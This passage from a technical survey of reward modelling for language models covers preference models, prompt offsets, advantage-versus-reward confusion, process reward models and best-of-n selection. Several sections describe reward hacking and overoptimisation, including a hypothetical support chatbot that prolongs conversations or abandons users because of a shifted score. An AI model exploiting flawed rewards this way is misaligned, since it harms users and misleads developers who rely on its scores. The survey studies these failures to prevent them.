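where Φ_N is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves this unchanged. A 90% preference could reflect a large gap with a lot of disagreement or a small gap with little. If labellers compare answers only within prompts, the multiplier can even differ from prompt to prompt, so a gap of 2 on one prompt need not mean more than a gap of 1 on another.

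Sometimes no set of scores fits the preferences. If labellers prefer A to B with log odds of 1, and B to C with log odds of 1, the Bradley-Terry model requires log odds of 2 for A over C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers who pay more attention to some pairs than to others. If they rush the comparison of A with C and the log odds drop to 1, no three scores can reproduce all three log odds. This inconsistency is visible in the data, but a steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats produces none. A Bradley-Terry model can fit such a habit perfectly, and the scores then combine it with what labellers would prefer on reflection.

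### Moving to another environment

A reward function learned in one environment may fail in another even if it was good enough in the first. Suppose an agent can pass a task to a software tool that succeeds half the time, and that success is worth +1 and failure −1. Passing the task on has an expected reward of 0. It would also be 0 if success were worth −3 and failure +3, so an expert who knows the odds would behave identically under either reward function. If an improved tool succeeds 90% of the time, the expected reward becomes 0.8 under the first function and −2.4 under the second.

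Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any expected rewards assigned to the state-action pairs whose consequences differ between the two environments, some reward function fits the data from the first environment perfectly and gives exactly those rewards in the second. The theorem requires rewards to depend on the state that follows an action. It applies to any data source that depends on the reward only through Q-values (the expected total reward from taking an action and then following a given policy), such as demonstrations by an optimal expert.

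Trajectory comparisons provide more information about the reward, because a labeller can compare a trajectory in which the tool succeeds with one in which it fails. They still don't constrain the reward of transitions that were unreachable in the first environment but are reachable in the second. Collecting data in several environments can reduce this ambiguity. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources always reduces ambiguity if each resolves some that the other doesn't.

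### A different constant for every prompt

If the data include comparisons between trajectories with different starts, only one free constant remains. Preference data for language models usually lack such comparisons, because labellers see two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the zero level of the scores is then arbitrary for each prompt.

Suppose two prompts have two answers each. The true scores are 2 and 1 on prompt A, and 5 and 4 on prompt B. A trained reward model gives the answers to prompt A scores of 7 and 6, and those to prompt B scores of 5 and 4. Its only error is a prompt offset of 5 on prompt A.

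| Quantity | True scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss when the better answer wins | 0.31 on each prompt | 0.31 on each prompt |
| Share of answers scoring at least 3 | 50% | 100% |
| Mean score | 3 | 5.5 |
| Prompt with the higher-scoring answers | B | A |
| Best answer to each prompt | the first | the first |
| Chance of the better answer under the KL-regularised optimal policy | 73% on each prompt | 73% on each prompt |
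| Mean difference between a model that always gives the better answer and one that always gives the worse | 1 | 1 |

The row for the KL-regularised policy assumes a penalty coefficient β of 1 and equal starting probabilities. The offset multiplies the weight of each answer to prompt A by exp(5/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. This happens for any β and any starting policy.

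The offset doesn't affect the difference between the two models' averages if both models answer the same prompts equally often, because it then raises both averages equally. If one model answered only prompt A and the other only prompt B, each with the better answer, the true difference would be −3 and the measured difference +2. A company can make this mistake by comparing this month's average score with last month's on whatever prompts users happened to send, even if its model hasn't changed.

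Real reward models score all prompts with one network, so their offsets are not random. A simple reward model might add two terms, one for factual errors in the answer and one for the subject of the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt have the same subject, so the subject term cancels and the loss does not constrain its weight. That weight depends on its value at the start of training and on any penalty on large weights. The model learns the weight on factual errors from comparisons on many prompts and applies it to all of them.

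The learned score levels may therefore be reasonable where prompts differ in the same features that distinguish good from bad answers within a prompt. Pairwise accuracy on answers to the same prompt cannot confirm this, because it also ignores any constant added to all of a prompt's scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a similar limit, that scores are comparable only between answers, or features of answers, that similar training comparisons connect. If labellers compare poems only with other poems, the data do not establish how a poem's score relates to the score of any other kind of text.

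### Comparing answers to different prompts

One remedy is to ask labellers to compare answers to different prompts. In the example, a labeller should prefer the best answer to prompt A over the best answer to prompt B about 5% of the time, because the true difference is −3. The learned scores predict 88%, so repeated labels for this pair would expose the error.

Preference data form a graph in which each answer is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. Within a connected group of answers, the Bradley-Terry model can determine the scores up to one added constant. If every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, there are at least as many groups as prompts, each with its own constant. Connecting 1,000 prompts takes at least 999 comparisons between answers to different prompts, each with enough labels to estimate a probability. A reward model that generalises well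 across prompts could need fewer.

Connecting the prompts restores the order of A and B and the 3-point gap between them. The same constant can still be added to every score in the dataset, so the mean score and the share of scores that are at least 3 remain undetermined.

Sun and colleagues recommend comparisons across prompts because they also make labels more accurate. Labellers make fewer mistakes when two answers differ greatly in quality, and answers to different prompts tend to differ more than two answers from the same model to one prompt. Their calculation assumes that the true scores of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution. Labellers order about 67% of pairs correctly if the square of the product of their sensitivity to score differences and the standard deviation of the scores is 1, and 84% if it is 10.

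They tested this on six language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, with 40,000 simulated labels per reward model. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers from 500 candidates than models trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, and smaller when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers to a prompt.

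However, prompt offsets do not affect which answer to a single prompt is picked as best, so these results support the argument about label accuracy but do not show whether the offsets improved. The labels also came from existing reward models, which can compare any two answers because they give every answer a score. People may not be able to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer to a tax question, and they may not agree with one another. If they applied a different standard to each kind of prompt, their comparisons would set the offsets to values that reflect those standards.

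### Ratings, thresholds and a zero point

Absolute ratings determine the level of a reward model's scores. If labellers rate every answer on the same scale from 1 to 9 and the model is trained to predict those ratings, adding 5 points to all its scores on prompt A would increase its loss. In principle, the ratings also determine the mean score, the share of scores above a threshold and the order of prompts, if labellers use the scale the same way on every prompt.

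A cheaper option is to let labellers reject all the answers they are shown. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, borrow this outside option from economic models of consumer choice, where a shopper may buy nothing. They set the score of rejection to zero, so that an answer's score becomes

$$R(x,y) = \log P(\text{choose } y) - \log P(\text{reject all}).$$

A positive score means that labellers are more likely to choose the answer than to reject everything. Rejection plays the same role here as the empty fragment does for trajectories. In Rho and Lee's experiments, a system that could withhold an answer when none scored high enough gave users 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-n. At least one dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs with no valid answer, but its developers removed those pairs before training.

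The zero point depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee expect labellers to demand more of a factual answer than of creative writing. If one of each scores 1, both exceed the standard for their own prompt by the same amount, but the factual answer may be much better in absolute terms. The share of acceptable answers is therefore meaningful, while the average score measures only how far answers exceed standards that differ between prompts.

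A developer can also easily move the zero point by accident. Suppose labellers see one answer at a time and reject 10% of them, and the developer resamples the data until half the cases are rejections. Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias gives log(0.5/0.9) − log(0.5/0.1), or about −2.2. Every score drops by about 2.2 points, so an answer that labellers would accept 85% of the time appears unacceptable.

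Fang and colleagues use two thresholds for each answer to fix both the level and the scale. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and that 84% of labellers place an answer above the lower one and 16% above the upper one. In a normal distribution, the thresholds are then one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean and standard deviation must both be 0.5. In a simulation, their method recovered both quantities, while models trained only on preferences did not.

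In their tests on real data, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from an existing reward model or an LLM judge. They scored every answer with it, subtracted the average, and placed the two thresholds at equal distances from the ends of the distribution. The new reward model therefore learns the older scorer's level. If that scorer was trained on comparisons within prompts, its prompt offsets were never checked, and the threshold labels pass them on to the new model. The method improved best-of-n and reinforcement learning on four datasets, but neither use requires correct offsets.

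*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Without any quality labels, the loss depends only on the probability that the preferred answer gets the higher rating. Moving both answers' ratings up one point doesn't change that probability, as long as neither reaches the end of the scale. Still, in a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers chosen by experts, the trained model mostly rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. The language model had probably already learned how people use such ratings in its earlier training.

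The researchers then labelled answers as good, normal or bad and trained the model to rate them 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. This roughly halved the calibration error of the 32-billion-parameter version, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Its average result on four reward-model benchmarks hardly changed, from 74.2 to 73.9, so a developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have seen no benefit from the labels. Most of the labels came from an AI system with simple manual corrections, and the researchers suspect that labelling errors reduced performance on some tasks.

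### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

So far, labellers have judged behaviour by the reward it earns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider people who judge the quality of decisions instead. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes on the way to a goal. A two-step segment along the best route and a two-step segment in the wrong direction both earn −2, but most people would prefer the first. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that human preference data fit a model based on decision quality better than one based on the reward within each segment.

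The relevant quantity is regret, here measured against the best possible decisions at each step. The regret of a single action is the negative of its optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where Q\* is the expected total reward of taking action a and then acting optimally, and V\* is the expected total from acting optimally throughout. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and all others have negative advantages. A program that fits scores to such preferences in the usual way learns advantages, although the developer believes they are rewards.

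For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, this amounts to a prompt offset. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the reward of the best possible answer. If the two answers to each prompt in the worked example are the only ones available, their advantages are 0 and −1 on both prompts. The developer can still pick the best answer or train a policy with a KL penalty, but can no longer tell that prompt B has much better answers than prompt A, and the share scoring at least 3 is zero.

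Exact advantages are also harmless as a training reward when an agent acts over many steps. Using them is a form of potential shaping with Φ = V\*, so it preserves the optimal policies. Knox and colleagues prove that this requires only that the maximum advantage in every state be exactly 0. Training on advantages can also speed up learning, because each action's score already reflects its long-term consequences.

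Learned advantages often do not meet this condition. If labellers always compare segments of equal length, adding a constant to the score of every step changes no comparison. Suppose a customer-support chatbot maximises its total score over a conversation. If the constant is +0.2, each good reply scores 0.2 instead of 0, so the chatbot can keep raising its total by prolonging the conversation indefinitely. If the constant is −0.2, solving the problem with five good replies scores −1 in total. Ending the conversation at once, which has a true advantage of −0.5, scores −0.7, so the chatbot abandons the user.

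Knox and colleagues tested the effect in 90 small grid worlds, varying the number of preferences, the length of the segments and the amount of noise. They compared using the learned advantages as rewards with taking the action that had the highest advantage in each state. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether any loop gave the agent a positive total reward and whether the best policy ended the task. A loop with a positive total kept the agent from finishing, and when every loop had a negative total, the agent finished too readily. Shifting the scores so that the maximum in each state was 0 removed the difference between the methods.

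They do not recommend this shift in general, because it could change the optimal policy if people do judge by reward. They suggest adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. In their experiments, this moved the maximum closer to 0 but did not remove the bias completely. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise adds 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset to compensate for the free constant. Tasks with a fixed number of steps avoid the problem because the constant adds the same amount to every trajectory.

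Standard RLHF also avoids this risk, because it treats each reply in a conversation as a separate task and ignores later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this choice is hard to justify if the scores are rewards but makes sense if they are advantages. The risk arises when developers add up the scores over a whole conversation or a long task.

Advantages also depend on the environment in which people judged the decisions. Passing a task to an unreliable tool may be a poor decision, and labellers will mark it down, but the same action may be the best one available once the tool improves. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on changed environments covers this case because advantages are computed from Q-values. If labellers judge by regret, their trajectory comparisons no longer stay usable when the environment changes, as they otherwise would, and the scores must be relearned from new labels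 whenever the consequences of actions change.

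## Scoring unfinished answers and single steps

A reward model can score an answer after every token (a word or part of a word), but standard training uses only the score after the last token. A developer who wants to abandon a bad answer halfway, or find the step where a solution went wrong, relies on the earlier scores, which standard training doesn't use.

In most language models, the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The score after token 50 is therefore the same whether the answer stops there or runs on for another 150 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry loss compares only complete answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give partial answers arbitrary scores. A real network uses the same weights at every position, which constrains these scores, so some of its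 accuracy on complete answers could carry over to partial ones.

Partway through an answer, users usually want the prefix value, which is the expected final score. Potential shaping leaves the reward of a single step undetermined, but the final scores and the policy together determine the prefix value. A developer can estimate it by letting the policy finish the answer many times and averaging the final scores. This takes a lot of compute, since sampling 16 completions after each of 20 steps means generating 320 completions to score one answer. A model that predicts the value directly would take far less compute to use.

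*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a partial answer by its best possible completion rather than by the average over completions. Suppose a risky beginning leads to a final score of 10 in one completion out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, while a safe beginning always leads to 5. The risky beginning averages only 0.1, but its best completion scores 10. A search thorough enough to find that completion should keep the risky beginning, but a policy that will write only one completion should keep the safe one.

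### Training every token to predict the final score

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* proposes one remedy, which is to train on partial answers and treat every beginning of a preferred answer as preferred. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta proposes Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which instead keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers and adds two terms that make each earlier score predict the final one.

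The lookahead term penalises the squared gap between each earlier score and the final score:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r(x,y_{\le k}) - \mathrm{sg}[r(x,y)]\big)^2.$$

Here K is the position of the last token, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the final score as fixed and adjusts only the prediction. The average final score is the prediction that minimizes squared error. If half the answers with a certain beginning get a final score of 3 and half get −1, the best prediction at that point is 1, which is the prefix value.

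The smoothness term compares each score with the next one:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_{\le k-1}) - \mathrm{sg}[r(x,y_{\le k})]\big)^2.$$

Each score sets the target for the one before it, starting with the final score and working back to the first. Without the stop-gradient, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so it would no longer be a pure prediction.

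Both terms match standard ways of training a value function in reinforcement learning. The lookahead term works like Monte Carlo learning, which fits each prediction to the total reward the agent eventually receives. The smoothness term works like temporal-difference learning, which fits each prediction to the next one. In RLHF the only reward arrives at the end, so the total from any point is the final score. TCRM uses the reward model's own final score as that reward, so any error in that score passes to the earlier predictions. If the model overrates long answers, a beginning that usually leads to a long answer will also score too high.

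Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The reward models were built on six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Mid-answer accuracy was the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher when both were scored at their halfway points. The ordinary reward model built on Qwen3 32B got 93.5% of pairs right from full answers but 60.1% from half answers. With TCRM, these figures were 93.6% and 88.9%.

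The ordinary Qwen3 4B model was right on 90.3% of full answers but only 50.4% of half answers, which is about chance. This is strong evidence against assuming that accuracy on full answers carries over to partial ones. TCRM improved half-answer accuracy using the same preference labels, so the failure came from the training loss and not from missing data. With TCRM, half-answer accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3 1.7B.

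The added terms can also make the final score less accurate, because the same network scores both unfinished and full answers. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, a lookahead weight of 0.01 raised half-answer accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% and left full-answer accuracy almost unchanged. A weight of 1 cut full-answer accuracy from 92.6% to 72.8%. Nikulkov recommends the stop-gradient to limit this loss, but in the paper's results, as labelled, full-answer accuracy at a weight of 1 was higher without it, at 83.8%.

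The resulting scores only approximate prefix values. If a score were exactly the expected final score, it would not help predict whether the final score would turn out higher or lower. But Nikulkov found that the higher the current score, the more the final score tended to exceed it, which means the model was not making full use of the text so far.

Scores for preferred answers also started too low, and scores for rejected answers too high. This alone is not evidence against TCRM. Even exact prefix values would show the same pattern, because grouping answers by which one eventually won selects those that turned out better or worse than their beginnings suggested. The error shrank as answers progressed but did not reach zero, because the score often jumps at the end-of-answer marker. Until that marker appears, the answer could still continue and add a mistake.

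Prefix values also depend on who finishes the answer, and TCRM learns from the completions in its training data. A TCRM version of Llama 3.1 8B was 84.6% accurate on half answers from its own dataset but 58.0% accurate on half answers from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Accuracy on full answers fell by a similar amount, from 92.1% to 62.6%, so changing datasets did not reduce accuracy more for half answers than for full ones.

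PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, normally trains a separate value model alongside the policy to predict the final score from each point in an answer. Nikulkov used a frozen TCRM as both the reward model and the value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward-model scores on held-out prompts. Nikulkov also tested a variant with a small trainable add-on. An LLM judge preferred the resulting language model on 33.7% of 1,000 prompts and the one trained with ordinary PPO on 34.3%.

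These results are weaker evidence for accurate prefix values than they may seem. With the settings in these experiments, PPO uses the value prediction only as a baseline to subtract from the final score. A poor baseline makes training noisier but does not change the average direction of the policy updates.

### Scores from a policy's own probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward computed from the language model's own probabilities:

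$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{k}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms up to any token gives a score for the partial answer, with no further training.

These partial sums have a precise meaning if π is the optimal policy for some reward r with a KL penalty. After k tokens, the sum is

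$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le k}\big] \;-\; \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x\big].$$

The term after the minus sign is the same for every answer to the prompt. The term before it is a kind of prefix value that gives extra weight to the best completions. With β = 0.05, as in Nikulkov's comparison, a prefix whose completions are equally likely to score 0 or 1 gets a value of 0.97, although their average score is 0.5. A much larger β would bring the value close to the average.

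Nikulkov compared the three kinds of model on the same preference data. Each cell gives accuracy on full answers, then on half answers.

| Starting model | Ordinary reward model | DPO implicit reward | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% / 48.0% | 78.2% / 73.6% | 84.2% / 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% / 52.0% | 83.0% / 77.8% | 90.4% / 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% / 60.1% | 83.4% / 79.7% | 93.6% / 88.7% |
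| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 82.6% / 78.3% | 93.6% / 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 84.4% / 79.8% | 92.5% / 84.7% |

The implicit reward gains 18 to 29 points on half answers in these models but loses 6 to 11 points on full ones. It beats TCRM on half answers in some of the smaller models, then levels off just below 80%. Some of the loss on full answers may come from the training setup, because the implicit models needed different software and a lower learning rate.

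Earlier work found that implicit rewards lose accuracy mainly on unfamiliar data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared them with ordinary reward models in three language models. On held-out data from the training dataset, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by as much as 7%.

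An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to a popular explanation of why language models are poor implicit reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Their implicit models picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than ordinary reward models, but never wrote a valid route.

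Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how training on one pair changes the scores of other answers. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation h of the whole answer, a list of numbers that tends to encode meaning. If training leaves the representations themselves unchanged, one update changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle.$$

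A paraphrase of the preferred answer has a similar representation, so its score rises too. In an implicit model, the change in score also depends on the exact tokens. Making "certainly" more likely leaves less probability for "sure", so the score of a paraphrase that begins with "sure" can fall.

To test this, they trained both kinds of model to score answers that agree with a statement above answers that disagree, using four handwritten answers of each type. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. The ordinary models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models ordered only about 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. In tests on real chat data, ordinary models also tended to do better on paraphrased or translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

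These experiments scored complete answers. Partial sums contain the same token-level terms, so they are probably sensitive to wording too. A developer who relies on them should test them on paraphrased beginnings of answers.

### Likely success and correct steps

Even an exact prefix value does not show whether the latest step is correct. Suppose a policy is partway through a mathematics problem and has two possible next steps. One contains a sign error, but the policy often corrects it later, so 60% of completions reach the right answer. The other is correct but leads to a difficult integral, so only 50% of completions do.

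If the final score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the prefix value is 0.6 for the step with the error and 0.5 for the correct step. A search for right answers from this policy should keep the step with the error, while a developer checking the reasoning should reject it. A stronger policy might succeed 70% of the time after the error and 90% after the correct step, which would reverse the order of the prefix values even though the steps were the same.

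Process reward models may predict either correctness or success, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, but correctness is stricter. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a partial solution as wrong from its first error onwards, whereas a prefix value can recover after an error. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where it should have 8. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct.

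Automated labels often mix the two. To avoid paying people to check every step, developers have a language model complete the solution K times from that step and compare its final answers with the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two labels based on the results: a soft label, which is the share of completions that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds. With eight completions, the sign error above would get a hard label of "correct" more than 99.9% of the time. A correct step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time would get a hard label of "wrong" about 66% of the time.

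*SCAN* (2025) concludes that a process reward model trained on such labels estimates how likely the completing model is to reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that the completing model often fails on hard problems even after a correct step, and adjusts the number of completions to the problem's estimated difficulty. More completions make the measured success rate more precise, but it still doesn't measure whether the step is correct. With hard labels, extra completions cause more correct steps to be labeled correct, but also more incorrect ones.

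A third quantity is how much a partial solution helps. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) compares a group of small models' chances of solving a problem with and without the partial solution. If they succeed 60% of the time with it and 80% without it, the partial solution hurts, even though its prefix value is fairly high. On a harder problem, a partial solution that raises success from 30% to 50% is useful.

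ProcessBench tests correctness directly by requiring a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and on correct ones, so a model that never reports an error scores 0. Nikulkov tested TCRM by treating a sufficiently large fall in the score from one step to the next as an error. In the example above, this rule fails if the prefix value was 0.8 before either step. The value then falls by 0.2 after the sign error and by 0.3 after the correct step, so any threshold that catches the error also flags the correct step.

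The Llama 3.1 8B version of TCRM averaged 44.9 after training on mathematics solutions labelled only by their final answers, and a DPO implicit reward model trained on the same data scored 43.2. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Size explains little of that gap, because a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 73.5, although both started from models specialised in mathematics. Step labels do not guarantee good results, because three other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on them scored between 26.6 and 42.1.

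A version of TCRM trained on general preference data scored only 23.7, although this kind of model had a half-answer accuracy of 84.7%. A model can therefore be good at predicting which answer will win but poor at finding mistakes.

How scores are converted into error reports matters less. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), scoring only the tokens in the current step, instead of the whole solution up to that point, raised an implicit model's average F1 from 23.8 to 25.4.

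### Linking steps to outcomes and learning reliability

Recent work tries to make step scores consistent with the final result. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict h(t), the probability that a solution first enters a wrong state at step t, given that it had not done so before. The probability that the solution has avoided a wrong state up to step t is then

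$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

If three steps have h values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, S(3) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Each step's reward is log(1 − h(t)), so a solution's rewards add up to the logarithm of S at its last step. Training pushes S at the last step towards 1 for solutions with the right answer and towards 0 for the others. It also teaches the model which step contains the first error.

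Zhang and colleagues define a wrong state as one from which a solution can no longer reach the right answer. This settles the conflict between correctness and success by assumption, because a solution that repairs a sign error counts as never having gone wrong. They describe S(t) as the likelihood of eventually reaching the right answer, but it covers only the steps so far. A correct step towards a difficult integral can have an S(t) of 1 even if the policy will fail half the time.

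The method still guided search better than the alternatives in most tests. Beam search repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial solutions and drops the rest. With 100 samples per problem and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, beam search solved 64.1% of the MATH500 problems using S(t), compared with 60.1% using an ordinary process reward model and 52.6% using an implicit one. An outcome reward model, which gives feedback on the final step, reached 60.7%. That result gives some support to the optimistic view, because a model built to judge outcomes was as useful during the search as one trained on individual steps.

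But with outcome labels alone, the new method did worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 44.8% of the time in a best-of-128 test on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues got 38.2% of answers right with no labels for first errors, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. An outcome label constrains only the product of the step probabilities. For example, h values of 0.5 and 0 give the same S(2) as 0 and 0.5, but they put the error in different steps.

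*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* still trains the model to predict the chance of success, but adds an estimate of how reliable each prediction is. Its training data record how many of 16 completions from each partial solution reached the right answer. When the true success rate is 60%, the share of correct completions has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so a model trained to match each share exactly would partly learn noise.

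The proposed model, BetaPRM, predicts a Beta distribution over the success rate, with mean μ and concentration κ. Training maximises the probability that this distribution gives to the observed number of successes. The uncertainty of a prediction is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Two partial solutions can have the same predicted success rate of 0.6 but different uncertainties, 0.28 if the concentration κ is 2 and 0.07 if κ is 50. An extra penalty discourages high κ when the predicted rate disagrees with the observed share of successes.

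The researchers used BetaPRM to choose among 16 solutions to each problem in four mathematics benchmarks, subtracting points from solutions with many uncertain steps. Across four starting models, this improved average final-answer accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points over a standard process reward model. They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop generating and which partial solutions to continue. With two of the models, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy on all four benchmarks.

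BetaPRM matched human labels of step correctness about as well as the standard model did, with differences in overall F1 from −0.6 to +1.2 points. Part of the improvement in selection may come from the new selection rule, and the improvement did not depend on better error detection.

The evidence favours testing mid-answer scores separately for each use. Scores used to choose which partial answer to continue should be compared with the success rate of the policy that will finish it. A high concentration in BetaPRM does not replace this test, because it describes confidence in the estimated success rate of the model that wrote the training completions. Scores used to find errors should be tested against labels for individual steps.

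## Choosing or training for the highest score

Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when scores are averaged over many answers, but choosing the highest score favours answers that the reward model overrates. The chosen answer's score is therefore too high on average, even if the errors over all answers average zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to exceed what the item is worth.

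### Selection with ordinary errors

Let an answer's true quality V and the reward model's error X be independent standard normal variables, and let the score be U = V + X. This reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of a high score is real. With both averages at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u.$$

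The two variances are equal here, so on average half of a high score is quality and half is error.

| Answers drawn | Rise in score | Rise in true quality | Rise in quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer still improves quality. Picking from 100 draws with this reward model gives answers as good as picking from 16 with a perfect scorer. But a developer who takes the rise in score as the rise in quality will overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

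Halving every score would make the winner's score equal its expected quality without changing any choice. But the developer needs reference labels to know that the right factor is one half. The factor also changes quickly with accuracy. Under the same assumptions, 90% of the rise in score is real if pairwise accuracy is 90%, but only 21% if it is 65%.

The gap between score and quality widens from 1.25 at 16 draws to 1.77 at 100. Quality also improves over that range, so this is not overoptimisation by the test in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). A widening gap is a reason to distrust the size of the reported gain, but it is not enough to show that the developer should stop.

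The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is the average logarithm of its density ratio, n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of F averages −1/n over the selected answers, so

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-16 costs 1.84 nats and best-of-100 costs 3.62. Even 60,000 draws cost only about 10.

### From pairs to the best of four

The benchmark in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models order pairs of answers and how often they pick the right one from four, using the same answers. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, differing in formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, they then produced prompts that call for its style, so that only that answer is right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of the specially trained reward models they tested, ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly but gave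 the right answer the highest of the four scores in only 49.16% of cases.

The 21-point drop overstates the decline, because guessing would get 50% on pairs but only 25% on sets of four. The reward model covers 40% of the distance from guessing to a perfect result on pairs, and 32% on sets of four.

Even that smaller drop can occur without a special weakness at selection. If every score has independent, normally distributed noise of the same size, and the right answer has the same lead over each wrong one, then a model that is 70% accurate on pairs will pick the right answer out of four about 47% of the time, slightly less than the measured figure. Zhou and Li conclude that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily lead to good selection. In their main results, however, the models rank in nearly the same order on both measures.

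This supports the optimistic view for mild selection among a few fixed answers. It provides little evidence about choosing the best of 1,000 draws, where rare errors matter more. Zhou and Li also did not train any policies against the reward models.

### When errors dominate the highest scores

In the Gaussian example, very large errors are as rare as very high quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when large errors are more common because the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

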